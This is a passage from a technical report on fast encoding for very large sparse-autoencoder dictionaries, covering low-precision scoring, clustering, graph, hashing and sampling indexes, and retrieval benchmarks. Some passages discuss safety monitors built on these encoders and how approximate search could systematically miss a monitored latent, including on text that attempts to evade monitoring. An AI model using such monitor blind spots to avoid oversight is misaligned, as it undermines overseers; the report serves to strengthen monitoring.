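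Poor code caused most of that imbalance. Amos later found that the second program read memory in a scattered pattern, and he made it 12.5 times as fast by rewriting it. At that speed it would take about 3.8 seconds, or 20% of the total, which roughly matches its share of the traffic. After he had tuned both versions, the fused one still trained the map 4.2 times as fast, although some of the gain came from other improvements.

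Fusion helps a sparse coder less because its scores take more work to compute. Amos's articles have about 11 nonzero entries each, so a score takes about 11 additions, while a latent's score takes *d* multiplications and additions. Writing a 16-bit score and reading it back moves four bytes. At the realistic H200 speeds assumed earlier, this takes about 333/*d* times as long as computing the score, or 5% at a width of 7,168 and 43% at GPT-2 small's width of 768. If the read-back reaches only 7.7% of the available bandwidth, as Amos's first version did, the 5% becomes about a third.

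Fusion also saves memory. For a batch of 8,192 tokens and 16 million latents, storing all the scores takes 275 GB, while storing only the 4,096 latents kept for each token takes about 0.2 GB. An encoder can then process large batches without splitting them.

### Low-precision scores with exact rescoring

An encoder can reduce the work in the matrix product while still scoring every latent by computing rough scores with fewer bits. It then computes exact scores for the candidates with the highest rough scores and selects the top k from those. The exact scores correct the candidates' order and strength, so the encoder misses a latent that belongs in the top k only if its rough score is too low to make it a candidate.

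The size of the error follows from the rounding. If the encoder stores a row's weights in steps of size Δ, each weight is off by up to Δ/2 in either direction, with a variance of Δ²/12. If these errors are independent, the error in the score has a standard deviation of

|x| × Δ / √12

where |x| is the length of the vector that the row multiplies.

This error matters only relative to the gaps between scores. Both can be measured in units of |w||x|/√d, the standard deviation of the score for a row in a random direction. The table shows how many candidates the encoder must rescore for the 64th latent to be among them 99.9% of the time, with activations rounded to 8 bits and a width of 7,168. It assumes that all 16 million scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, which puts the 64th highest about 4.5 units above the mean. It also assumes that each row has its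 own step size and that the row's largest weight is four times its typical weight.

| Bits per weight | Score error, in units | Candidates to rescore | Size of the low-precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.013 | 80 | 120 GB |
| 4 | 0.17 | 700 | 60 GB |
| 1 | 0.76 | 660,000 | 15 GB |

The list grows so quickly because scores crowd together below the cutoff. Real scores are not exactly normal. Active latents may stand out more clearly than they would under a normal distribution, which shortens the list, but groups of near-duplicate latents lengthen it. An engineer should set the length by comparing rough and exact scores on a sample of tokens. For a JumpReLU coder, the list should include every latent whose rough score is above its cutoff or only slightly below it.

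Storing values in fewer bits saves time only if it reduces the bottleneck. When Amos went from 32 bits per value to 16, the search ran 1.65 times as fast with a good memory layout but only 1.07 times as fast with a scattered one, where the bottleneck was waiting for individual reads.

In large batches, arithmetic limits encoding speed. An H200 multiplies 8-bit matrices up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so an 8-bit scan could halve the 250 GPU-hours estimated earlier for encoding Goodfire's 3 billion tokens with 16 million latents. The whole job, including 480 hours for the language model, would then finish about 17% sooner. Storing the weights in 4 bits wouldn't speed up the arithmetic further on an H200, which has no 4-bit matrix units, although newer Blackwell GPUs do. One-bit codes would be slower than exact encoding, because fetching 660,000 full rows for each token takes about 2 milliseconds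 of GPU time, while scoring the whole dictionary exactly takes 0.3 milliseconds.

For a single conversation, memory traffic limits speed, so low precision helps more. Exact encoding takes 6.3 milliseconds per token on eight H200s. An 8-bit scan halves that, and a 4-bit scan reduces it to about 1.6 milliseconds. Even one-bit codes become attractive, at about 0.6 milliseconds including rescoring.

Rescoring can also guarantee an exact result. The error in a score is at most the length of the row's rounding error times |x|, and the encoder can store that length for each row. If m is the largest possible error for any latent, every member of the true top k has a rough score no more than 2m below the kth highest rough score. Under the normal model, with 8-bit weights and unrounded activations, about 28,000 latents score that high. Reading their full rows adds only 0.4 GB to the 120 GB scan, so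 a monitor on a single conversation could halve its memory traffic without losing any of the top k latents.

Without the guarantee, the errors affect some latents more than others. A row's rounding error is the same for every token, so a latent that responds to one narrow kind of text may score too low each time that text appears. At 8 bits the error is small enough to affect only latents near the cutoff, but at 4 bits or fewer it could make the search miss the same latent repeatedly.

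Subtracting the offset b_pre from the activation before the scan reduces the error, because the error grows with |x| and centred activations are usually shorter. McDougall and colleagues fold the offset into the encoder's parameters. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in a low-precision scan the rounded weights then multiply the longer, uncentred activation. Activations can also contain a few very large numbers. If one step size covers them all, the smaller numbers lose most of their precision, so the encoder should handle the largest coordinates separately in 16 bits.

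## Building a search index over a trained dictionary

An index can save more work than a faster scan because it avoids reading most encoder rows. The trained weights stay the same, so any latent the search reaches still gets its exact score. However, the search may miss some latents that exact encoding would activate.

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) sorts indexes into four families: clusters, graphs, hash tables and trees. Trees divide the space with repeated cuts. *Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) reports that they perform poorly in high dimensions, so they are an unlikely choice for activations with thousands of coordinates. A different approach, coordinate sampling, needs no stored structure and computes only part of each inner product.

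### Clustering the encoder rows

Take a dictionary of 2^24 latents, about 16.8 million, which is the size of the largest one that Gao and colleagues trained. An algorithm such as k-means divides the encoder rows into 16,384 clusters. It assigns each row to the nearest of 16,384 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats. The average cluster has 1,024 latents, and the engineer stores their rows next to each other in memory. To encode a token, the encoder then does the following:

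1. It computes the inner product of the activation with each of the 16,384 centres.
2. It keeps the 128 clusters whose centres score highest.
3. It computes the exact score, including the bias, of every latent in those clusters.
4. It applies TopK or the latents' cutoffs to these scores.

This takes 16,384 + 128 × 1,024 = 147,456 scores per token instead of 16.8 million, about 114 times fewer. The search can miss a latent only if it skips that latent's cluster. Clustering also works with both kinds of selection rule, because the encoder can return however many members score above their cutoffs.

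Building the index takes very little compute. Each pass of k-means compares every row with every centre, which takes as much arithmetic as encoding 16,384 tokens exactly. At Kimi K2's width of 7,168, each pass takes about five seconds on one H200.

The search is weakest at choosing clusters. A centre is the mean of its members' rows, so its inner product with an activation is the average of its members' inner products. The encoder therefore searches the clusters with the highest average scores, but it needs those containing the highest individual scores. An active latent barely raises its cluster's average if the other 1,023 latents are unrelated to the token, so the encoder can miss it.

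### How batches reduce the saving

For a single token, the clustered encoder reads only 0.9% of the weights. But in a batch of 8,192 tokens, it searches each cluster for an average of 64 tokens (8,192 × 128 / 16,384). If it selected clusters independently and evenly for each token, practically every cluster would be selected for at least one token, so the GPUs would still read nearly all the weights. The work also splits into 16,384 small matrix products, each between about 1,024 rows and 64 activations, so the GPU uses each weight only 64 times per read, well below the H200's threshold of about 206.

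The table gives the estimated time per batch on eight H200s at a width of 7,168, assuming that clusters are equally popular and that the small products run as fast as the hardware allows.

| Tokens in batch | Share of weights read | Exact encoding | Clustered encoding | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 6.3 ms | 0.055 ms | 114 |
| 64 | 40% | 6.3 ms | 2.5 ms | 2.5 |
| 170 | 74% | 6.4 ms | 4.6 ms | 1.4 |
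| 1,024 | 100% | 38 ms | 6.3 ms | 6 |
| 8,192 | 100% | 308 ms | 6.3 ms | 49 |
| 32,768 | 100% | 1,230 ms | 10.8 ms | 114 |

The speedup is lowest for batches of one or two hundred tokens. A monitor that encodes one new token from each of 64 conversations would encode at most 2.5 times faster, and an 8-bit scan of the whole dictionary would make it twice as fast without skipping any latents.

The small products save little time in large offline jobs. Encoding Goodfire's 3 billion tokens takes 250 GPU-hours, which a speedup of 49 reduces to about 5 and a speedup of 114 to about 2. That difference is negligible beside the 480 hours for the language model, so an engineer would do better to use the spare time to open more clusters.

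Real programs will fall short of these speedups because they have to group more than a million token-cluster pairs for a batch of 8,192 tokens, and because clusters vary in size and popularity. Uneven popularity can also help, since a batch then needs fewer different clusters. *Deja Vu* (2023), which describes a way to skip inactive neurons in a language model, reports that the number of neurons a batch needed grew more slowly than the batch did. It suggests grouping similar inputs so that they share more neurons.

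### Turning inner products into distances

Many indexes search for the smallest distance, which gives the wrong ranking when the stored vectors differ in length. One added coordinate corrects it. Hezel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search for High-Dimensional LLM Embeddings*, use this version, where v is a stored vector, q is the query and M is at least the length of the longest stored vector:

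ṽ = (v, √(M² − |v|²)) and q̃ = (q, 0)

|q̃ − ṽ|² = |q|² + M² − 2 q · v

Every extended vector has length M, so the first two terms of the distance are the same for all of them. The nearest vector is therefore the one with the largest inner product. *Asymmetric LSH (ALSH) for Sublinear Time Maximum Inner Product Search (MIPS)* (2014) described an earlier version that added several coordinates and gave only approximately the right ranking.

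In the earlier example with six latents, a search by distance wrongly returned latents 3 and 2. Latent 1 has the longest row there, with a squared length of 10 including its bias. Setting M² = 10 gives the six latents added coordinates of 0, 3, 3, 2.4, 3 and 1.8. Their squared distances from the query become 37.8, 37, 34.2, 36.2, 37.3 and 38.5, so the nearest two are now latents 3 and 4, the correct answer. However, the farthest latent is only 6% farther from the query than the nearest.

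Unequal lengths make this crowding worse, and a single very long row is enough to affect the whole dictionary. Suppose that most encoder rows have length 1 but the longest has length 4. Each row of length 1 then gets an added coordinate of √15, or about 3.87. Two such rows that were perpendicular now have a cosine of 15/16, and each row's cosine with the query shrinks to a quarter of its earlier value. The exact ranking does not change, but an index that works by direction has to separate vectors that point almost the same way.

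The added coordinate can still be worth using. Hezel and colleagues entered a 2026 contest to find the 30 largest inner products among 256,000 vectors from a Llama model, each with 128 entries and with differing norms. Adding the coordinate cut their graph search time for the full set of queries from about 100 milliseconds to 33. When they instead scanned all the vectors using compressed codes that kept only direction, recall was 0.08.

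One remedy for unequal lengths is to sort the dictionary's rows into buckets of similar length and search each bucket separately, as in LEMP, an index that Abuzaid and colleagues describe. M then only has to be as large as the length of the longest row in its bucket. Subtracting the offset b_pre from the activation first also helps, as in the six-latent example.

For coders with fixed cutoffs, such as JumpReLU, the engineer can scale every extended row (w_i, b_i − θ_i) to length 1 and search by angle, without adding another coordinate. A latent is active when the dot product of its extended row with (x, 1) is positive, and dividing the row by its length doesn't change the sign. Scaling doesn't work for TopK, because it can change which scores are highest.

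### Why activations are hard queries

Approximate search works best when the correct results are much closer to the query than everything else. A simple calculation suggests that a sparse coder's active latents are not much closer to the query than its inactive ones.

Suppose 64 latents are active, each with strength 1, and their rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation is the sum of these rows, so its length is √64 = 8. Its inner product with each active row is 1, so the cosine is 1/8 = 0.125. With k such latents, each row has a cosine of 1/√k with the activation.

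The inactive latents also have nonzero cosines with it. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction is close to normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. At a width of 4,096 that is 1/64, or 0.016. The largest of n independent standard normal values is about √(2 ln n), a result that Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, also relies on. For 16.8 million directions this is 5.8, so the best random direction reaches a cosine of about 5.8/64 = 0.09. (The formula runs slightly high at this size, and a more precise estimate is 0.085.)

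The active latents still score highest, so exact encoding finds them, but they are only slightly closer to the activation than other vectors are. If all the vectors have length 1, an active latent is 1.32 from the activation, the closest random direction is about 1.35 away and an average latent is 1.41 away. Jääsaari and colleagues measure the difficulty of a query by its relative contrast, the average distance to all stored vectors divided by the distance to the kth nearest. Here it is 1.07, where 1 would mean that the kth nearest vector is no closer than average. If the 64 nearest vectors had a cosine of 0.8 with the query, the relative contrast would be 2.2.

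The margin depends on the width d and the number of active latents k. The active latents drop to the level of the best random direction when k reaches d/(2 ln n), where n is the total number of latents. For 16.8 million latents, this threshold is about 123 active latents at a width of 4,096, 215 at Kimi K2's width of 7,168 and 23 at GPT-2 small's width of 768.

This calculation is an idealization, and trained dictionaries may differ from it in several ways:

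- **Strengths are unequal.** If one of the 64 latents is four times as strong as the others, its cosine rises to 0.45 and theirs fall to 0.11. An index would then find the strongest latent easily but have more trouble with the rest.
- **Reconstructions are incomplete.** If the dictionary explains 65% of the activation's variance, the lowest figure for the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the cosines fall from 0.125 to about 0.10.
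- **Related latents overlap.** If each pair of active rows has a cosine of 0.1, each active latent's cosine with the activation rises to 0.34. However, an inactive latent that overlaps equally with all 64 reaches 0.30. The right region is much easier to find, but the right latents within it are not.
- **Encoder rows differ from decoder vectors.** Training may tilt an encoder row away from directions that often interfere with it, which could raise or lower its cosine with the activations that it detects.

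We can use the same idealization to estimate how well clustering would work. Let c be the cosine between a row and the centre of its cluster. If the row's latent is active, the centre's expected cosine with the activation is 0.125 × c, while the cosines for unrelated centres are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/64. To rank among the top 128 of 16,384 centres, a centre needs a cosine about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If all clusters are equally tight, recall is approximately as follows.

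| Cosine of rows with their cluster's centre | Share of active latents found |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 98% |

Clustering can work only if the dictionary consists of families of similar latents. If the encoder rows pointed in random directions, their cosine with the cluster centre would be below 0.1 and the index would be useless. A cosine of 0.5 with the centre means that the members have an average cosine of about 0.25 with one another. The eleven San Francisco latents that Templeton and colleagues found may form such a family, but a cluster here would have to contain about a thousand members. Smaller clusters would be tighter but would require more centres. With 64 latents per cluster, there would be 262,144 centres, and comparing the activation with all of them would take more work than the whole search does now. An engineer can measure the cosine by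 running k-means on the encoder rows, which takes a few minutes.

Indexes that guarantee an exact answer also work poorly when cosines are small. One such index, MAXIMUS by Abuzaid and colleagues, groups the queries instead of the stored vectors. For each group, it uses the angles between vectors to calculate an upper bound on each stored vector's score with any query in the group, and it skips vectors whose bound is too low. Most encoder rows are at about 90 degrees to any given activation, while the active latents in the idealized case are at 83 degrees. The bound can rule out a typical inactive row only if every activation in the group is within about 7 degrees of the group's centre (a cosine of 0.99), so the index skips almost nothing when activations are less similar than that.

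### Walking a graph of latents

A graph index links each latent to a few others with similar rows, and the search follows these links towards higher scores. Liu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which keeps a list of the best latents found so far, up to a fixed length:

1. Put a starting latent on the list.
2. Take the highest-scoring latent on the list whose links the search has not yet followed.
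3. Compute the scores of all the latents it links to, and add them to the list.
4. If the list is too long, drop the lowest-scoring latents.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search has followed the links of every latent on the list, then return the top k.

The engineer builds the graph by inserting latents one at a time. For each one, they use the same walk to find the most similar latents already in the graph, then link it to them. HNSW, the best-known graph index, adds sparser upper layers whose longer links bring the walk to the right area quickly.

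With 32 links per latent and a list of 1,000, a walk that follows the links of 1,000 latents computes at most 32,000 scores, about 500 times fewer than exact encoding. A longer list makes the walk less likely to get stuck among latents that score better than their neighbours but are not the best overall.

The graph walk is hard to run in batches because each step depends on the scores from the last, and each token follows its own path through rows scattered across memory. *RSLM* (2026), which describes a method for compressing stored vectors, notes that graphs often answer a single query faster at the same recall, while clustering uses less memory and processes batches faster. Graphs are therefore more plausible for monitoring one conversation than for encoding a large collection of text.

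Activations pose another problem for graphs because the latents in an encoding need not be near one another. If two stored vectors both have a cosine of 0.9 with a query, their cosine with each other is at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62, so a search that finds one has probably found a path to the other. At a cosine of 0.125 there is effectively no such constraint. In the idealized case, the 64 active latents are all perpendicular, and the search has to reach 64 separate places in the graph.

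There is also little to guide the search toward an active latent. A latent whose row has a cosine of 0.5 with an active row has an expected cosine of only 0.06 with the activation. In a dictionary of 16.8 million random directions, about 500 unrelated latents would score at least as high.

One possible remedy is to link latents that are often active on the same tokens, even if their rows are not similar. Jääsaari and colleagues note that when queries differ greatly from the stored vectors, building the index with a sample of real queries can speed up the search considerably. Users of a sparse coder can do this easily, because they can generate as many sample activations as they want.

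Unequal row lengths have another effect on graphs whose links are chosen by largest inner product. Liu and colleagues examined four datasets of 137,000 to 5 million vectors. The longest 5% of vectors made up between 87.5% and 100% of the true top-10 results, even in a music dataset where the 95th-percentile length was only 1.16 times the median. These vectors also received 3 to 20 times as many links as the average vector, and the walks computed 81% to 100% of their inner products with them.

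For those datasets the imbalance was useful, since the long vectors were usually the right answers. In a sparse coder it would be harmful if latents with short encoder rows were sometimes active but had few links leading to them, because the walk could then miss them on every token. Liu and colleagues reduced the imbalance by adding a second graph based only on angle. Their search first finds vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the query, then follows those vectors' inner-product links. The angular graph may provide few good starting points in a sparse coder, because the cosines between activations and encoder rows are small. An engineer considering a graph should first check how much the encoder rows vary in length.

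### Hashing

A hash index gives each vector a short code and puts vectors with the same code in the same bucket. SimHash, a standard method, makes each bit of the code from a random direction. The bit records whether the vector's inner product with that direction is positive or negative. Two vectors at an angle θ get the same bit with probability

1 − θ/π

To search, the encoder computes the activation's code and scores only the latents in the matching bucket. Close vectors can still get different codes, so the index uses many tables, each with its own random directions.

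The method relies on close vectors agreeing on each bit of the code much more often than unrelated ones. An active latent with a cosine of 0.125 to the activation is about 83 degrees away from it and agrees on each bit with probability 0.54, compared with 0.5 for a perpendicular latent. With 10-bit codes, the active latent lands in the activation's bucket 0.21% of the time and a perpendicular one 0.10% of the time. Finding 90% of the active latents takes about 1,100 tables, and the activation's buckets in those tables together contain about two thirds of the dictionary. With 20-bit codes, those buckets contain 39% of the dictionary, but the index needs about 520,000 tables, which would take up about 26 terabytes at three bytes per entry.

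Pham likewise explains, in general terms, that the largest inner products in high dimensions are often small compared with the lengths of the vectors, so hashing needs long codes and many tables. The added coordinate makes this worse. If the longest row is four times as long as the others, an active latent's probability of agreement falls from 0.54 to 0.51.

The encoder can also use the codes as rough scores by scanning all of them and counting matching bits. The codes need about 3,900 bits for a typical active latent to score five standard deviations above a perpendicular one, which is nearly one bit per coordinate at a width of 4,096. At that length, the method is a full scan at one bit per weight rather than an index, and it needs the long rescoring lists that one-bit codes require.

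Pham's own method, CEOs, also uses random directions but sorts all the stored vectors along each one in advance. At search time, it reads only the sorted lists for the directions most and least aligned with the query. On many large datasets, practical versions ran at least 100 times as fast as a full scan and found at least 90% of the top 10. Pham often used only 10 directions per query. By Pham's error formula, with 1,024 directions to choose from, a single list estimates the cosine of a unit-length row with a standard deviation of 0.27. To distinguish a cosine of 0.125 from zero by five standard deviations, the encoder would have to combine more than 100 lists.

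### Sampling coordinates

Instead of skipping latents, an encoder can skip coordinates. Tiwari, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Maximum Inner Product Search in High Dimensions*, developed a method called BanditMIPS that estimates every inner product from a few coordinates and spends more effort on the promising ones. Applied to a dictionary, it would work as follows:

1. Start with every latent as a candidate.
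2. Choose a coordinate at random and, for each candidate, multiply the activation's value there by the encoder row's.
3. Update each candidate's average product and the range in which its true average probably lies.
4. Drop every candidate whose range lies entirely below that of the current best.
5. Repeat until one candidate is left, or until the number of samples reaches d. In the second case, compute the remaining inner products in full.

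The method needs no preparation, so it would work even during training, when the encoder rows keep changing. A variant returns several results by keeping the k best candidates instead of one.

The number of coordinates needed depends on the gaps between scores, not on the width. If Δ is the gap between a latent's average product and the best one, the method samples on the order of (1/Δ²) × log(n/(δΔ)) coordinates for that latent, where δ is the permitted probability of error. On a film-ratings dataset of 4,000 vectors with 6,000 coordinates each, BanditMIPS used one-twentieth as many multiplications as the next best method and still found the right answer.

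Tiwari and colleagues counted multiplications rather than measuring running time, and their main tests used only thousands of vectors. Sampling scattered coordinates suits a GPU poorly, because its matrix units work on dense blocks of numbers. The method also suits a dictionary poorly, because a dictionary has millions of latents but only thousands of coordinates.

The gaps are the more serious problem. In the idealized case, an active latent's average product exceeds that of a perpendicular latent by only 0.125 times the standard deviation of a single product. A simple test at five standard deviations needs (5/0.125)² = 1,600 of the 4,096 coordinates. The paper's guarantee has larger constants and requires more than 4,096 coordinates for 16.8 million latents, so the method would compute every inner product in full. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that if the stored vectors' coordinates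 all come from the same distribution, the gaps shrink as the width grows and the saving can disappear.

Without the guarantee, an encoder could score every latent on the same 1,024 coordinates and rescore the best candidates. To keep 98% of the active latents in the idealized case, it would have to rescore about 220,000 latents per token. This would cut the arithmetic to about 26% of that needed for exact encoding, but fetching that many scattered rows for each token would probably take more time than the reduced arithmetic would save.

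### What researchers have tested

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published test of a standard index on a trained sparse coder, so the estimates above rest on calculation and on results from other kinds of data.

The closest experiment, in *Deja Vu*, found approximate search much slower than exact computation. Each neuron in a language model's MLP sublayers has a row of input weights, and the neurons whose weights have the largest inner products with the input matter most, so finding them is the same search problem. For OPT-175B, which has a width of 12,288, searching took more than 10 milliseconds with HNSW, which ran on the CPU, and more than 4 with FAISS, a widely used search library. Computing the entire sublayer exactly took 0.2 milliseconds. *Deja Vu* attributes the slow searches to the high dimension and the difficulty of running such data structures on a GPU.

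That comparison may not hold for a very large dictionary. A sublayer of OPT-175B has about 49,000 neurons. The encoder in the clustering example has 16.8 million latents and about 100 times as many weights as the sublayer's two matrices combined, so exact encoding of one token would take about 20 milliseconds at the same speed. Search time usually grows much more slowly than the number of stored vectors, so an index that is too slow to help with 49,000 neurons could still be faster than exact encoding with 16.8 million latents.

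The search itself was accurate enough for its purpose. With HNSW used to select which 10% of neurons to compute in the smaller OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 14.2 to 14.4. But perplexity may not rise even if the search misses the same neuron every time, whereas a safety monitor that depends on one latent would fail completely if the search always missed it.

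*Deja Vu* replaced the index with a small neural network trained to predict which neurons matter. *Amortizing Maximum Inner Product Search with Learned Support Functions* (Olausson, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the index, for maximum inner product search in general, with networks trained to predict the best stored vector directly from the query. The method assumes a fixed set of stored vectors and queries from a fixed distribution. A finished dictionary that encodes one kind of text meets both conditions. However, the method predicts only the single best vector, and a sparse coder needs dozens.

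Research on sparse coders themselves has taken other directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines how much accuracy a trained encoder loses compared with solving an optimisation problem for each input, but does not focus on search speed. EleutherAI, an open research group, trained transcoders with encoders designed to be faster to search, but this requires training a new dictionary instead of indexing an existing one.

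The missing experiment would take little compute. Gemma Scope 2 includes public dictionaries of about a million latents, and one pass of k-means with 4,096 clusters takes less than a second on an H200. Encoding a few million tokens exactly would then give the correct answers needed to measure recall, both on average and for individual latents.

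## What retrieval benchmarks predict about speed and recall

Nobody has published a test of an index on a trained sparse coder, so the best available evidence comes from benchmarks of indexes on other kinds of vectors. The broadest is VIBE, in which Jääsaari and colleagues tested 22 open-source implementations on 19 datasets. Each dataset holds between 188,000 and 21 million vectors, and each vector has between 128 and 5,120 entries. The queries resemble the stored vectors in 11 of the datasets, as when a news article is used to find similar articles, but differ from them in the other 8, as when a line of text is used to find images. Encoding belongs with the second group, because activations and encoder rows are different kinds of vectors.

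### Speed at a fixed recall

An index can reach higher recall by examining more vectors, which takes longer, so benchmarks compare methods' queries per second at the same average recall. VIBE searches for the 100 best matches to each query and runs each method on a single CPU core. On all 11 datasets with matching queries, a graph index was the fastest at 95% recall. Clustering indexes generally came next, and trees and hashing were much slower. The three fastest graphs, Glass, SymphonyQG and NGT-QG, all compute at least some of their scores from compressed vectors.

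Graph indexes outperformed clustering indexes by a wider margin on a larger collection. Jääsaari and colleagues score each method by its average throughput over recall targets from 90% to 100%, divided by the fastest method's throughput at 90%. On 769,000 news articles, the graph index Glass scored 0.67 and the best clustering index 0.25. On the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, the graph index SymphonyQG scored 0.76 and the best clustering index 0.07. Vectors in both datasets have 1,024 entries.

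For the news articles, the best method answered about 4,000 queries per second at 90% recall. Jääsaari and colleagues also tested GPU indexes on an NVIDIA V100, a model from 2017. The fastest was CAGRA, another graph index, which answered about 100,000 queries per second when it processed all 1,000 test queries in one batch. Graph indexes can therefore work well on GPUs despite their irregular memory access, at least for batches of this size.

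Exact search would be competitive with these GPU speeds. Scoring every vector in the news collection takes 1.6 billion operations per query. The V100's peak is 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, enough to score about 80,000 queries per second, not counting the time to select the top results. For a million vectors of ordinary width, a GPU index may therefore be little faster than exact search. An encoder with 16 million latents at Kimi K2's width needs about 150 times as much arithmetic per token as this search needs per query, so an index could save far more.

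### Relative contrast and hard queries

Average recall hides large differences between queries. Jääsaari and colleagues grade queries by relative contrast, which is the average distance divided by the kth-nearest distance. The hardest queries have values close to 1. The measure requires true distances, so it has no useful meaning for raw inner products.

Jääsaari and colleagues compared the 100 hardest queries with the 100 easiest on two datasets, using each method's fastest setting that averaged at least 90% recall. Glass and LoRANN, a clustering index, found nearly all the right answers to the easiest queries. On the hardest, Glass found 81% for scientific abstracts and 83% for landmark photographs, while LoRANN found 73% and 77%. SymphonyQG had a smaller gap between easy and hard queries.

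In a sparse coder, search difficulty would depend on how many latents a token activates. In the idealized case of equal strengths and perpendicular rows, a token with 10 active latents has a relative contrast of about 1.21, and one with 150 has about 1.04. Lower contrast makes search harder, so an index tuned for good average performance would probably do worst on the tokens with the most active latents.

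### Queries unlike the stored vectors

*RoarGraph* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harder a search becomes when the queries come from a different source than the data being searched. In a test on 10 million images from the LAION collection, an HNSW graph search had to find 95% of the 10 nearest images. It visited 1,568 vectors when the query was an image and 14,374 when it was text.

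Clustering had the same problem. On three datasets, searching the 50 nearest clusters found more than 97% of the right answers when the queries were the same kind of data as the stored vectors, but 91%, 20% and 52% when the queries were text.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons: text queries are far from all the stored vectors, and their nearest neighbours are 1.3 to 2.1 times as far from one another as usual. A graph walk that finds one neighbour is therefore not close to the rest, and the neighbours are spread over many clusters. An activation's active latents are likely to be scattered in the same way.

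VIBE's results on mismatched queries vary with the dataset. For text and image searches, all the general-purpose methods slowed down, but the best of them still beat the methods designed for such queries. Jääsaari and colleagues caution that this advantage may be partly due to better-optimized code.

Two other datasets have vectors closer in width to activations. They represent each document by a single vector of 2,048 or 5,120 entries that summarizes many shorter ones. Search methods had to examine many more candidates on these datasets, and many of the methods struggled to reach the highest recall.

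VIBE's two attention datasets are the closest published match to encoding. An attention layer in a language model uses two learned matrices to compute a query vector and a key vector from each token's activation. A token draws most of its information from the earlier tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with its query. Finding those keys is maximum inner product search. As in encoding, the queries come from activations and the stored vectors come from a different learned source.

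Jääsaari and colleagues took 257,000 keys from a version of Llama-3-8B as it processed *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, and 188,000 from Yi-6B as it processed *Pride and Prejudice*. Each vector has 128 entries. The mismatch between queries and stored vectors was much greater than in the text and image datasets. By one measure, the distance between the Llama queries and keys was about 260 times the distance between two samples of keys, while the ratio for the text and image datasets was below about 100.

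On both attention datasets, the general-purpose graph methods, Glass and a standard version of HNSW, did not reach 50% recall at any setting. Plain clustering did better. It also beat clustering with compressed vectors, probably because the compression had been fitted to the keys and distorted their scores with the queries. RoarGraph, LoRANN and the tree-based method MLANN, all fitted to a sample of queries, gave the best results.

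An experiment in *RetrievalAttention* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the queries cause the difficulty. With real queries, a clustering index had to scan 30–50% of the keys to find more than 95% of the top 100. With keys as the queries, it had to scan only 1–5%. Testing an index over encoder rows by searching for other encoder rows would give similarly misleading results, so the test queries have to be real activations.

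### Fitting an index to its queries

All the successful methods learn, in different ways, from sample queries whose correct answers are known. For an encoder, the sample queries are activations, and their correct answers come from exact encoding. With 16 million latents at a width of 7,168, exact encoding of a million tokens takes about five minutes on one H200.

RoarGraph uses it to choose the links of a graph. Applied to a dictionary, it would work roughly as follows:

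1. Encode the sample exactly and list the highest-scoring latents for each token.
2. Link each token's top latent to others on the same list, leaving out most links that would be redundant.
3. Discard the sample tokens and keep the links.
4. Search this graph for each latent's own row, and link the latent to similar ones found along the way.

The graph then connects latents that are active together, even if their rows are nearly perpendicular. Chen and colleagues found that RoarGraph was 1.8 to 3.6 times as fast as earlier graphs on text queries. The last step matters because the sample never reaches some stored vectors. In an illustration with 100 LAION images, 7 had no links before that step. A latent that is inactive throughout the sample would depend entirely on links to similar rows, which predict activations poorly.

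*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search as a Multi-Label Classification Problem* (Hyvönen, Jääsaari and Roos, 2019) describes MLANN, a method that treats search as classification. MLANN builds many randomized trees, each of which divides the space of queries into regions. In each region, a stored vector's score is the share of the region's sample queries that have that vector among their nearest neighbours. For a new query, the search averages each vector's scores across the regions that contain the query, one per tree, and computes exact distances for the vectors with the highest averages.

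If a latent were active on 30 of the 1,000 sample tokens in a region, its estimate there would be 0.03. If it were active on no token in the whole sample, its estimate would be zero everywhere and the search could never return it. A latent with a density of one in ten million has about a 10% chance of being active in a sample of a million tokens.

*LoRANN* (2024) learns an approximation to the scoring step within each cluster. It replaces the cluster's matrix of stored vectors with the product of two thinner matrices, fitted to predict the inner products for sample queries. For a cluster of 1,024 latents at a width of 7,168, exact scoring takes 7.3 million multiplications, while the approximation takes about 260,000 with an inner dimension of 32. The encoder can then rescore the best candidates exactly.

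A trained network can also choose which clusters to search. In *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing*, Mazaré, Szilvasy and colleagues (2025) grouped attention keys into 1,024 clusters and trained a small network to predict from a query what share of the attention falls in each cluster.

For an encoder, the network would predict which clusters contain active latents. This would avoid the main weakness of plain clustering, which is that it chooses clusters by their average scores. With 16,384 clusters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units, the network would take about 24 million multiplications per token, compared with 117 million for scoring all the centres. Because the encoder would still score every latent in the selected clusters, it could find a latent that never appeared in the sample if the network selected the right cluster.

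Olausson and colleagues, whose network predicts only a single best match, instead move the query toward that prediction before searching the clusters.

Any fitted index may work worse on unfamiliar text. Mazaré and colleagues trained their network on books, and on English question answering it examined only 3.7% of the keys. On a mathematics task with long lists of numbers, the clusters it chose were so large that it examined 48%. On a task that required looking up entries in a long list, it examined 22% and the model's score still fell from 21.4 to 7.4. A sample for a safety encoder should therefore include the unusual text the encoder will have to handle, such as code, other languages and attempts to evade monitoring.

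### How evenly an index spreads its errors

Two indexes with the same average recall can spread their misses very differently across questions. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched MS MARCO for the 10 nearest passages to each of about 6,900 questions, using a graph index, DiskANN, and a clustering index, ScaNN, both set to an average recall of 0.9. DiskANN found all 10 passages for 76.6% of the questions but none for 4.8%, while ScaNN found none for about 0.9%.

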